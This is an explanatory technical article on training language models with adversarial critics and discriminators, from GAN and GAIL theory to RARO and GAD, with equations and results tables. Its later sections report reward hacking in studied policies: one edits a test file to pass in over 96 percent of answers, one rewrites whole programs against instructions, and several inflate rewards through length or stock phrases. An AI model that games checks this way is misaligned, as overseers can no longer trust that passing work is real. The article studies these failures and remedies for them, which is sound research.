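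$$\min_{q}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log(1 - D(y))]$$

The best possible discriminator has a simple form. A single image contributes $p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1-D(y))$ to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1-D(y))$, and therefore

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + q(y)}$$

An image that is three times as common in the data as among the generator's outputs gets 0.75, and one equally common in both gets 0.5. With $D^*$ as the discriminator, the value of the game is $-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q)$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. In theory, then, the generator ends up matching the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything.

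$D^*$ depends on how often the expert and the policy each produce an output, so it can help against reward hacking. Suppose that 2 percent of the expert's stories contain the word "galactic" and 90 percent of the policy's do. Judging by that word alone, the best discriminator would give a story containing it a score of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 0.02. Like a fixed reward model, the discriminator scores one story at a time, but it can detect the overuse because it learns from samples of the policy's current writing.

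The theory assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update. That would take too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single updates of the two networks. They found that a discriminator can reject a poor generator's images so confidently that the generator gets almost no gradient to learn from. They also warned that a generator trained too long without a discriminator update can collapse onto a few outputs.

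### From images to actions

Learning from an expert's recorded behavior raises a similar problem, since the recordings show what the expert did but contain no reward. The simplest approach, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on expert answers works the same way, with the next token as the action. In behavioral cloning, a small mistake can lead the policy to a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

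Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward under which the expert's behavior is the best available, and then trains a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that a discriminator can supply such a reward while the policy trains. Their objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{expert}}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{policy}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

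where $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action and $H(\pi)$ a measure of the randomness of the policy $\pi$. The labels are the reverse of those in the image game, with $D$ high for the policy's actions and low for the expert's. The policy treats $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost, so it learns to choose actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. With the best discriminator, the policy again minimizes a Jensen-Shannon divergence, this time between the situations and actions that it produces and those of the expert.

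Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. But the method needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert on the true reward had. They suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning, and the later text methods generally begin with some form of supervised training.

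### Why sampled words block the gradient

An image generator doesn't need reinforcement learning to learn from a discriminator. An image is a grid of brightness values, and the gradient shows how the discriminator's output would change if a pixel were slightly brighter. That gradient then passes back into the generator's weights. In text, the gradient can't pass back through the step where the model picks a word. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, point out that a "slight change" to a word makes little sense, because the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to the change.

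Their solution was to treat the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as its reward. A policy gradient needs only the score of each sampled text:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[D(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $D$, so discrete words are not a problem. But the policy learns less from each sample, because it receives only one number for a whole text, whereas an image generator receives a gradient for every pixel. To give individual words their own rewards, Yu and colleagues had the model complete each unfinished text several times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completions. They reported better poems, speeches and music than supervised training produced.

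This estimate is noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the text. In *ACTUAL*, Goyal, Ke and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the noise with a value estimator (the "critic" in actor-critic methods), which predicted the discriminator's final score from an unfinished text. They still had to train the generator on real text first, because otherwise the signal was too poor for it to learn anything meaningful.

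### Text GANs before large language models

Many variants of SeqGAN followed, but their reported gains did not hold up well. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) compared these variants with models trained only by maximum likelihood, the standard supervised method. The comparison depended on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature below 1, a model picks its most likely words more often, which makes the text more fluent but less varied.

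One popular benchmark used artificial sentences from a fixed, randomly initialized network. Because this network could compute exactly how improbable any sentence was, it was also used to score the sentences a model generated, with lower scores being better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best adversarial model 6.91. A model trained by maximum likelihood scored 9.40 at the normal temperature, but lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved this to 5.50 without further training. At a temperature close to zero it scored 4.58, although it then produced the same sentence every time. The benchmark measured only quality, so a model could score well by producing less varied sentences.

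Caccia and colleagues therefore measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures. The supervised model matched or beat the adversarial ones throughout. On news text, the adversarial model LeakGAN scored 0.27 for overlap with real news, where higher is better, and 0.51 for overlap among its own sentences, where lower is better. The supervised model at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41. The generator's output became much less random as soon as adversarial training began, which could make the text look better without improving the underlying model. The best adversarial runs used long supervised pre-training and very small learning rates, so they stayed close to the supervised solution.

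The later methods start with pretrained language models, so the generator can already write fluent answers and the discriminator can already read them. Yu and colleagues used a small recurrent generator that learned language from the task's own dataset, and a small discriminator that started from random weights. The task is also different. Text GANs mostly produced sentences without a prompt, so variety mattered as much as quality, whereas a user who asks a question usually wants one good answer. The later papers do not test which of these differences matters most. They also compare methods mainly on quality, so they leave open how much variety the policy loses.

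### Deriving a reward from expert answers

Cai and colleagues call their method RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It addresses a problem with demonstrations for models that reason before they answer. Supervised training makes the expert's answer $y$ to a question $x$ as probable as possible. If the model first writes a reasoning trace $z$, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

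$$\pi(y|x) = \sum_{z} \pi(y, z \,|\, x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible traces of only ten tokens, and the traces in these experiments are up to 2,048 tokens long. The data contain the expert's poem or solution but not the thinking behind it, so the trainer cannot pick out the right trace either.

Cai and colleagues take a detour through a reward. They look for a reward $r_\phi$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, whose best policy would make the expert's answers probable. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for any reward has the closed form that also underlies DPO. Its logarithm is

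$$\log \pi^*(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r_\phi(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

The first term does not depend on $\phi$. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ is itself a sum over every possible answer, but training needs only the gradient of its logarithm, and this works out as an average over answers that $\pi^*$ would write. The gradient of the expert answers' log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore

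$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

Each update raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's. Unlike in DPO, $Z(x)$ does not cancel, but its effect can be estimated from samples. In practice the samples come from the current policy rather than $\pi^*$, so the gradient is exact only if the policy has fully adapted to the latest reward.

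The reward still needs a concrete form. Cai and colleagues use a language model as the critic, which reasons in writing about an answer and then labels it "expert" or "policy". The reward $r_\phi$ is the probability $c_\phi$ of the label "expert". Since $\nabla c_\phi = c_\phi \nabla \log c_\phi$, raising this probability on expert answers is the same as reinforcing the critic whenever it outputs "expert". Lowering it on the policy's answers is the same as reinforcing the label "policy", because the two probabilities add up to 1. The whole gradient thus reduces to two rules:

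- The critic earns 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.
- The policy earns 1 if the critic labels its answer "expert" and 0 otherwise.

Both models can therefore train with GRPO. In the original image game, the discriminator does best by outputting $p/(p+q)$, a graded score. Here the critic earns a point per correct label, so it does best by always naming the likelier author. A perfect critic would give an answer either 1 or 0, however close the two probabilities were.

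### One model in both roles

In the final version of RARO the critic reads two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, and can also declare a tie. Its prompt asks which poem or solution is better, but its reward depends only on who wrote the answer it picks. For the mathematical tasks the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
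| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic gets a higher expected reward from calling a tie than from guessing when its best guess has less than a 55 percent chance of being right. For poetry, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.5, the same as the average reward from guessing at random. Cai and colleagues added the pairing and the tie option to keep the reward informative as the policy approaches the expert's level.

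The same language model plays both roles, with different prompts. One round of training works as follows:

1. The model, as policy, writes 16 answers to each question, each with its own reasoning.
2. The model, as critic, compares each answer with the expert's, and its verdict determines the policy's reward.
3. The critic then practices on a batch of pairs, half of them new and half from a replay buffer of earlier answers, and earns its own reward.
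4. A single GRPO update combines both sets of rewards with a KL penalty.

The update maximizes $\lambda_{\text{pol}} J_{\text{pol}} + \lambda_{\text{crit}} J_{\text{crit}} - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where $J_{\text{pol}}$ and $J_{\text{crit}}$ are the GRPO objectives for the two roles. The weights $\lambda$ set how strongly each role learns. They were equal for the Countdown puzzles, but the critic's weight was twice the policy's for poetry and eight times the policy's for general mathematics.

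Using one model as both policy and critic saves memory, and Cai and colleagues expected each role to benefit from what the other learned. On general mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.3 percent with a shared model and 39.4 percent with separate ones. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the difference could be chance. *Code-A1*, which trains a critic to write test cases, uses separate models because a single model could earn reward by writing easy tests for its own programs. RARO limits that risk by rewarding each verdict only for identifying the expert, so the critic gains nothing directly when the policy does well.

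### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poems

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that had no prior training in long reasoning. They compared it with other methods that used the same demonstrations. Iterative DPO trained the policy to prefer the expert's answer to its own, without a critic. With a likelihood reward, the policy reasoned first and then received a reward based on the probability it gave to the expert's answer. They also trained with a verifier, which shows what was possible with a reliable check.

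| Method | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath accuracy, 7B (%) | Poetry win rate, 7B (%) | Poetry score, 7B (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 | 54.0 |
| Supervised training | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 | 65.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 | 66.5 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 | 55.4 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 77.3 |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – | – |

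In Countdown, where four numbers must be combined to make 24, RARO scored 3.3 points below training with a verifier, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. This is the most favorable case for a critic, since a few lines of arithmetic show which answer is right. The demonstrations came from GPT-5, and the researchers removed every puzzle that it failed to solve, so the expert's answer was always correct. In one of the paper's examples, the trained critic works out both expressions and picks the one that equals 24.

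The policy had learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 combinations, noted that each was too high or too low, and found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) on the twentieth attempt. Searching takes many tokens, so with only 256 for reasoning, RARO solved 33.1 percent of the puzzles, fewer than the supervised model did. With 2,048 tokens it solved 54.4 percent, and the same model solved 61.3 percent with 4,096. The supervised model solved 40.7 percent at every length, presumably because it had learned to answer without searching.

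DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 harder problems, and checking an answer often means solving the problem. RARO achieved roughly 60 percent of the improvement that a verifier gave at 7 billion parameters, and 55 to 59 percent at the two smaller sizes. The "expert answers" in this experiment were only final results, because the researchers discarded the worked solutions. Every pair that the critic read therefore included the answer key, unlabeled. The experiment shows how much a policy can learn when the critic has to work out which of two results is the key, but not that the method works without correct answers.

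Supervised training on short demonstrations slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these math problems. Such demonstrations teach a model to state a result immediately, which prepares it poorly for mathematics. Training with the critic leaves the policy free to develop its own reasoning, because the critic evaluates only the final result.

Poetry is the only one of the three tasks with no correct answer. The demonstrations were about 40,000 English poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the results on 256 held-out prompts. It preferred the best policy's poem to the original in 64 cases (25.0 percent), compared with 15 after supervised training. The win rate grew with model size, from 7.8 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 17.2 percent at 3 billion. No human readers took part, so the result depends on GPT-5's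 judgment. The improvement over supervised training is far too large to be sampling error, and GPT-5's scores for individual poems also favored the policy.

Iterative DPO also treats the expert's answer as better than the policy's, but its results were erratic. Over three rounds, the poetry score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 48.6 to 10.3 to 29.3, and accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4 to 32.2 percent. With each pair, DPO pushes the policy toward one expert answer. In RARO, the critic compares each of the policy's attempts with the expert's answer, and GRPO reinforces the attempts with the highest rewards. The policy can therefore improve without assigning high probability to text it would never write.

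### Training cost and choosing among answers

A step of RARO took 310 seconds on Countdown, against 270 seconds for training with a verifier on the same hardware. On DeepMath it took 330 seconds against 250. RARO's steps were thus 15 to 32 percent longer. RARO also needed more steps to reach the same accuracy on Countdown, because the critic has to learn to tell the model's answers from the expert's before its rewards are of much use. The difference in computing requirements is larger when RARO is compared with supervised training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning needed 32 H100 processors, while supervised training ran on eight.

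After training, the critic can help choose among the policy's answers. Cai and colleagues had the policy write up to 16 answers to a question and ran a knockout tournament among them. The critic read each pair four times, and its majority vote decided the match. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.8 percent with one answer to 68.4 percent with 16. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 54.4 to 75.0 percent. A tournament among 16 answers has 15 matches, so it requires 60 readings by the critic in addition to generating the answers.

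The tournament barely helped on poetry. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate stayed at 25.0 percent, and its score rose only from 77.3 to 79.2. During training the critic always compared a human poem with one from the policy, but in a tournament both poems come from the policy. The critic's ability to recognize a human poem seems less useful for choosing the better of two machine-written ones. In mathematics the critic's skill carries over, because recognizing a correct result works the same way whoever wrote it.

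### Learning from a stronger model's text

The expert can also be another language model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) to train small open models to match GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model that returns text but not the probabilities behind it. Their discriminator is a copy of the policy with an added layer that outputs one number, $D(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, without reasoning or writing any text.

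The discriminator trains with the Bradley-Terry loss of an ordinary reward model. The teacher's answer $y_T$ always takes the place of the preferred answer, and the policy's answer $y_S$ that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_T) - D(x, y_S)\big)$$

The policy generates eight answers per prompt, and GRPO uses the discriminator's scores for them, $D(x, y_S)$, as rewards. Unlike a fixed reward model, the discriminator trains on the new answers at every step.

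It is possible to work out what this reward converges to. Take one answer from the teacher and one from the policy, in random order. The odds that the first is the teacher's depend on how much likelier each answer is under the teacher's distribution $p$ than under the policy $\pi$. The loss is lowest when the scores reproduce those odds, which means

$$D^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

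This is the GAN discriminator's $p/(p+q)$ on a different scale, with $\pi$ in place of $q$. The constant drops out because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. The average of $\log(p/\pi)$ over the policy's own answers is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, so updating the policy against a perfect discriminator reduces the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher.

Supervised training on the teacher's text reduces the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$. This divergence is large when the policy gives little probability to something the teacher writes, so a small model has to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write. $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ is large when the policy writes something the teacher would not, so a small model does better to concentrate on what it can imitate well. Chi and colleagues showed the difference on a toy problem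 in which the teacher's outputs formed several clusters among ten numbers and the policy could represent only one cluster. Supervised training spread the policy's probability over all ten numbers, while GAD concentrated it where the policy could match the teacher.

### The warm-up stage

GAD begins with a warm-up, one pass through the data in which the policy trains on the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell them from the policy's. Two passes of adversarial training follow. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method scored 50.8 on a test set of chat prompts, where GPT-4o graded each answer against its own answer to the same prompt. The score fell to 49.7 without the policy's warm-up and to 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the 49.2 for supervised training.

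Chi and colleagues attribute the first drop to the wide gap between an untrained policy and the teacher, which makes their answers too easy to tell apart. Goodfellow and colleagues had encountered the same problem with images. In the second case, the policy had already trained on the teacher's answers. The discriminator lagged behind it and did not give informative enough feedback for the policy to improve on its warm-up.

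Training a 3-billion-parameter policy with a stronger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the original GAN loss, which classifies each answer on its own, lowered the same policy's score from 48.9 to 47.9.

### Results against supervised training

The training data were 200,000 chat prompts with GPT-5-Chat's answers. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on held-out prompts of the same kind and the average over three other sets of instructions.

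| Model | Test prompts | Untrained | Supervised training | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| | Other sets | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| | Other sets | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| | Other sets | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chat | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| | Other sets | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
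| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| | Other sets | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD scored higher in every row. On unfamiliar prompts, supervised training hardly helped the Qwen models and made the largest one slightly worse, while GAD improved all three by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The supervised models shared more short phrases with the teacher but got lower grades, which suggests they learned the teacher's wording more than its quality. In a second experiment, which used Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher for the two Llama models, GAD scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

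The largest policy, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on the chat prompts, and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. The policy is unlikely to be better than its teacher, so the grades probably reflect something besides ability. Length may have affected them, because GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when grading. The policy's answers to these prompts averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the supervised model.

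Longer answers don't explain the whole improvement, though. On a set of 80 questions called Vicuna, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote 521 tokens per answer before training and 518 after GAD, but its score rose from 47.3 to 49.4. Human annotators also compared answers from three of the models. They preferred GAD to the untrained model and to supervised training more than half the time in almost every comparison, and preferred the alternative less than 30 percent of the time.

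Chi and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.8, so they did not make the comparison across temperatures that exposed the weakness of text GANs. A policy that has learned to concentrate on its best answers has an advantage at any fixed temperature, and the supervised models might have closed part of the gap at a lower temperature.

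## When a critic rewards resemblance to the expert and not quality

A discriminator is rewarded for telling the expert's answers from the policy's, and it can use any difference between them. The expert's answers may be better, but they may also be longer, use more headings, favor certain phrases or contain different mistakes. These differences are often easier to detect than quality. The policy can then raise its reward by copying the expert's habits without improving its content.

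### How a stock opening can earn the reward

Suppose an expert and a policy answer history questions. The expert is right 95 percent of the time, and the policy is right half the time. The expert begins 90 percent of its answers with "In short", and the policy begins 10 percent that way. For each, the opening is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The best discriminator scores an answer $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the rates at which the expert and the policy produce answers with the same detectable features.

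| Answer | Detects only the opening | Detects opening and correctness | Detects both, after the policy has copied the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the opening | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Right, without it | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Wrong, with the opening | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong, without it | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A discriminator that can't judge historical accuracy can score answers only by their opening. If GRPO samples one right and two wrong answers without the opening and one wrong answer with it, the average reward is 0.30. Only the wrong answer with the opening scores above that average, so the update reinforces it and suppresses the other three, including the right one. Once the policy uses the opening as often as the expert does, every answer scores 0.50 and training stops, with half the answers still wrong.

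At first, even a discriminator that knows enough history to detect every error gives 0.47 to a wrong answer with the opening and only 0.17 to a right answer without it. Once the policy has copied the opening, correctness is the only remaining difference, so the reward depends on it. Retraining the discriminator can therefore overcome a shortcut if the discriminator can judge the content.

### Shortcuts that trained discriminators have used

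*Limitation Learning* (2025) applied Ho and Ermon's method to dialogue. The replies with the highest rewards consisted of a word and a question mark, while those with the lowest contained only question marks. A few sequences of random tokens also received high rewards.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) measured how a discriminator used length as a shortcut. Despite the title, their demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. The discriminator receives only eight numbers about each answer, not its text. These are a judge model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic model combines these numbers, their squares and their products into a probability that the answer came from GPT-5.1. The model is simple enough that the researchers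 could read its weights, and they found that greater length raised this probability.

They then froze this discriminator and trained Qwen2.5-3B against it, starting from a version already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator rated a random answer from the expert, GPT-5.1, as more "expert-like" than a random answer from the policy only about 8 percent of the time. When the researchers refitted the discriminator during training, the policy's answers stayed near 648 tokens and scored about the same as GPT-5.1's.

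A judge model compared the quality of each policy's answers with that of the original Qwen model's answers. The supervised starting point won 79.0 percent of the decided comparisons. Training against the frozen discriminator lowered this win rate to 58.1 percent, while training against the refitted one raised it to 85.8 percent.

Removing length from the eight numbers worked almost as well, reaching 83.7 percent with a frozen discriminator and 84.6 percent with a refitted one. Removal was the better remedy for policies that skipped supervised training. Refitting can stop a runaway habit, but a distracting feature can still do harm. For these policies, the refitted discriminator reached 72.1 percent with length and 84.6 percent without it.

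Being able to tell which model wrote an answer also does little to help a critic choose good answers. In a separate test, Wiliński and colleagues fitted discriminators that scored a GPT-5.1 answer above a GPT-OSS-20B answer in 83 percent of random pairs for adults and 91 percent for children. When these discriminators picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, their pick beat a random alternative only 58.2 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

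### Sorting examples by answer instead of by author

One reply to the objection changes what the discriminator has to detect. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic on worked solutions, which they call traces, and sort them by their final answer:

- The positive examples are the expert's traces and any policy traces that reach the same answer as the expert.
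- The negative examples are policy traces that reach a different answer and copies of the expert's traces with errors inserted.

The positive and negative groups now both contain text by both authors, so a stock opening is a much weaker clue. Without the inserted errors, all the expert's text would be positive. For arithmetic, a program flips signs, changes numbers slightly or swaps the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical and scientific questions, a ChatGPT model writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option.

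The critic gives a probability $D(y_t)$ to each token $y_t$, having read everything up to that point. It learns by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log D(y_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log\big(1 - D(y_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the trace and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. The researchers tried counting only the last token, every fifteenth token, or all of them. The reward for a token is $\log D(y_t) - \log(1 - D(y_t))$, which is positive when the critic considers the trace more likely good than bad. Tokens that don't count take the reward of the next one that does. The policy's update averages these rewards over the trace and gives every token the same advantage, so even the most detailed critic doesn't tell GRPO which step was wrong.

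The table shows the percentage accuracy of R-AIRL, the last-token version, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason).

| Task | Model | Supervised training | R-AIRL, last token | Reward from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
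| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat supervised training in seven of nine comparisons, but only the GSM8K gains, of about 14 to 16 points, clearly exceed each score's uncertainty of roughly two points. Scoring more tokens made training less stable. When every token was scored, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 38.4 percent on GSM8K.

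An ablation on Qwen2.5-3B tests the objection to discriminators. When the critic learned to separate expert text from policy text, the policy reached 31 percent on GSM8K, and the critic's rewards correlated more strongly with format (0.28) than with correctness (0.18). Sorting the text by final answer instead raised accuracy to 56 percent and the correlation with correctness to 0.47. Adding all the inserted errors raised that correlation to 0.54 and cut the correlation with format to 0.11. The errors barely changed the policy's accuracy, but they made the critic better at choosing among finished answers. When it chose from 16 candidates, accuracy rose by 18 points, compared with 8 without the errors.

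The critic can also point to mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the token rewards. The drop fell within one token of the error in 48 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12 percent by chance. The test favored the critic because its training data contained the same kinds of errors.

Comparing final answers with a correct expert's amounts to using an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of verifiers. Where such a key exists, using it directly as the reward is probably better, judging by the table. The critic's advantage is that it can later score answers to questions that have no key. Poems can't be sorted this way, because two good poems on the same theme don't share a final answer. The researchers did not test any open-ended writing.

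### Multiplying correctness by resemblance

A second reply leaves correctness to a separate check and asks the discriminator only about manner. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the check}\,] \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the answer, and $\phi$ selects what the discriminator reads. A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. In the history example, the stock opening would still raise the reward for right answers, but no longer for wrong ones. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, since its output on the others never affects the reward.

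The policy's average reward is its pass rate times the average of $D$ over its passing answers. With the best discriminator, that second factor is

$$\sum_z \frac{\rho(z)\,\pi(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

where $\rho(z)$ and $\pi(z)$ are the rates at which humans and the passing policy answers show the features $z$. It equals 0.5 when the two distributions match and 0 when they don't overlap. The product doesn't give correctness absolute priority. A policy that passes 65 percent of the time with an average $D$ of 0.2 earns 0.13, and it would gain by dropping to 50 percent if that raised $D$ to 0.4.

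Adding the two rewards instead would give a failing answer some reward for its style, and an answer that cheats the check would keep its reward for passing. Multiplying by the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ could give a correct answer a lower reward than a wrong one, because the log-odds are negative for any answer that looks like the policy's, while a wrong answer gets zero.

Damani and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B repaired faulty Python programs, with unit tests as the check and human repairs as demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent. Training on the tests alone raised accuracy about as much, but that policy rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Adding the discriminator kept the edits close in size to human repairs. Training with the discriminator alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

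The second task was Countdown-Code, where the policy must solve an arithmetic puzzle and return a test file unchanged. It can cheat by editing the test. A reward from the test alone led to cheating in more than 96 percent of answers, and a KL penalty at either of two strengths didn't prevent it. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1 percent and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. The discriminator's ability to tell the policy's answers from the expert's was an advantage here. Cheating spread briefly around step 30 and then receded, presumably because it had become a sign that the policy had written the answer. About 10 percent of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, also cheated, so the method worked despite some bad examples.

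The third task was story writing, with popular stories from Reddit as demonstrations. No program can check a story for correctness, so a judge model instead decided whether the policy's story was better than the human one. The same model wrote a short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator read this description instead of the story. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied on length, and the policy's stories alternated between getting longer and getting shorter.

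The policy's win rate against the human stories rose from 2 to 22 percent, according to GPT-5.5, a different and stronger judge. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but about 30 percent of the resulting stories were overwritten and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. The discriminator kept the policy's stories more varied and closer to the human mix. It could correct the first judge's errors about story quality only where those errors made the stories look unlike human ones.

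On its own, the discriminator improved stories only marginally and barely improved accuracy on the puzzles. Cai and colleagues got much larger gains on poems and similar puzzles without any check. Their critic reasons in writing before it decides and is prompted to pick the better answer, so it may start out closer to judging quality. Nobody has compared the two designs on the same task.

### When resemblance is the goal

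Some tasks have no standard of quality apart from the examples. If a publisher wants copy in its house style, or a novelist wants a draft in their own voice, the policy should also learn sentence length, favorite phrases and stock openings. A discriminator suits these tasks because it can learn habits that nobody has written down. It can still rely too heavily on one habit and neglect the rest, as it did with length.

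The size of a program repair belongs in this group because programmers want to recognize their own code afterwards. Fitting an answer to its audience belongs here too. Wiliński and colleagues trained a single policy with separate discriminators for adults and children. Its answers beat the original model's in 80.1 percent of decided comparisons for adults and 91.5 percent for children.

For a medical answer or a biography, resemblance to the expert is only a proxy for quality, and an answer that sounds like a doctor's but gives the wrong dose leaves the reader worse off. Such tasks need a separate check on the content, or at least a discriminator whose input leaves out features the policy could easily copy. The policy then gets no reward for matching those features. In stories and poems, resemblance is part of the goal, because a human range of tones is worth copying for its own sake, but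 a story that sounds human can still be dull.

### Whether the expert's level is a ceiling

Under a reward for resemblance alone, the best a policy can do is match the expert, including the expert's mistakes. Suppose the policy in the history example improves until it is right 99 percent of the time, against the expert's 95. The best discriminator then scores a right answer at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or 0.49, and a wrong answer at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83. It would favor errors over right answers until the policy made as many errors as the expert. A real discriminator might not detect the expert's errors. The reward then wouldn't make the policy less accurate, but it wouldn't improve it further either.

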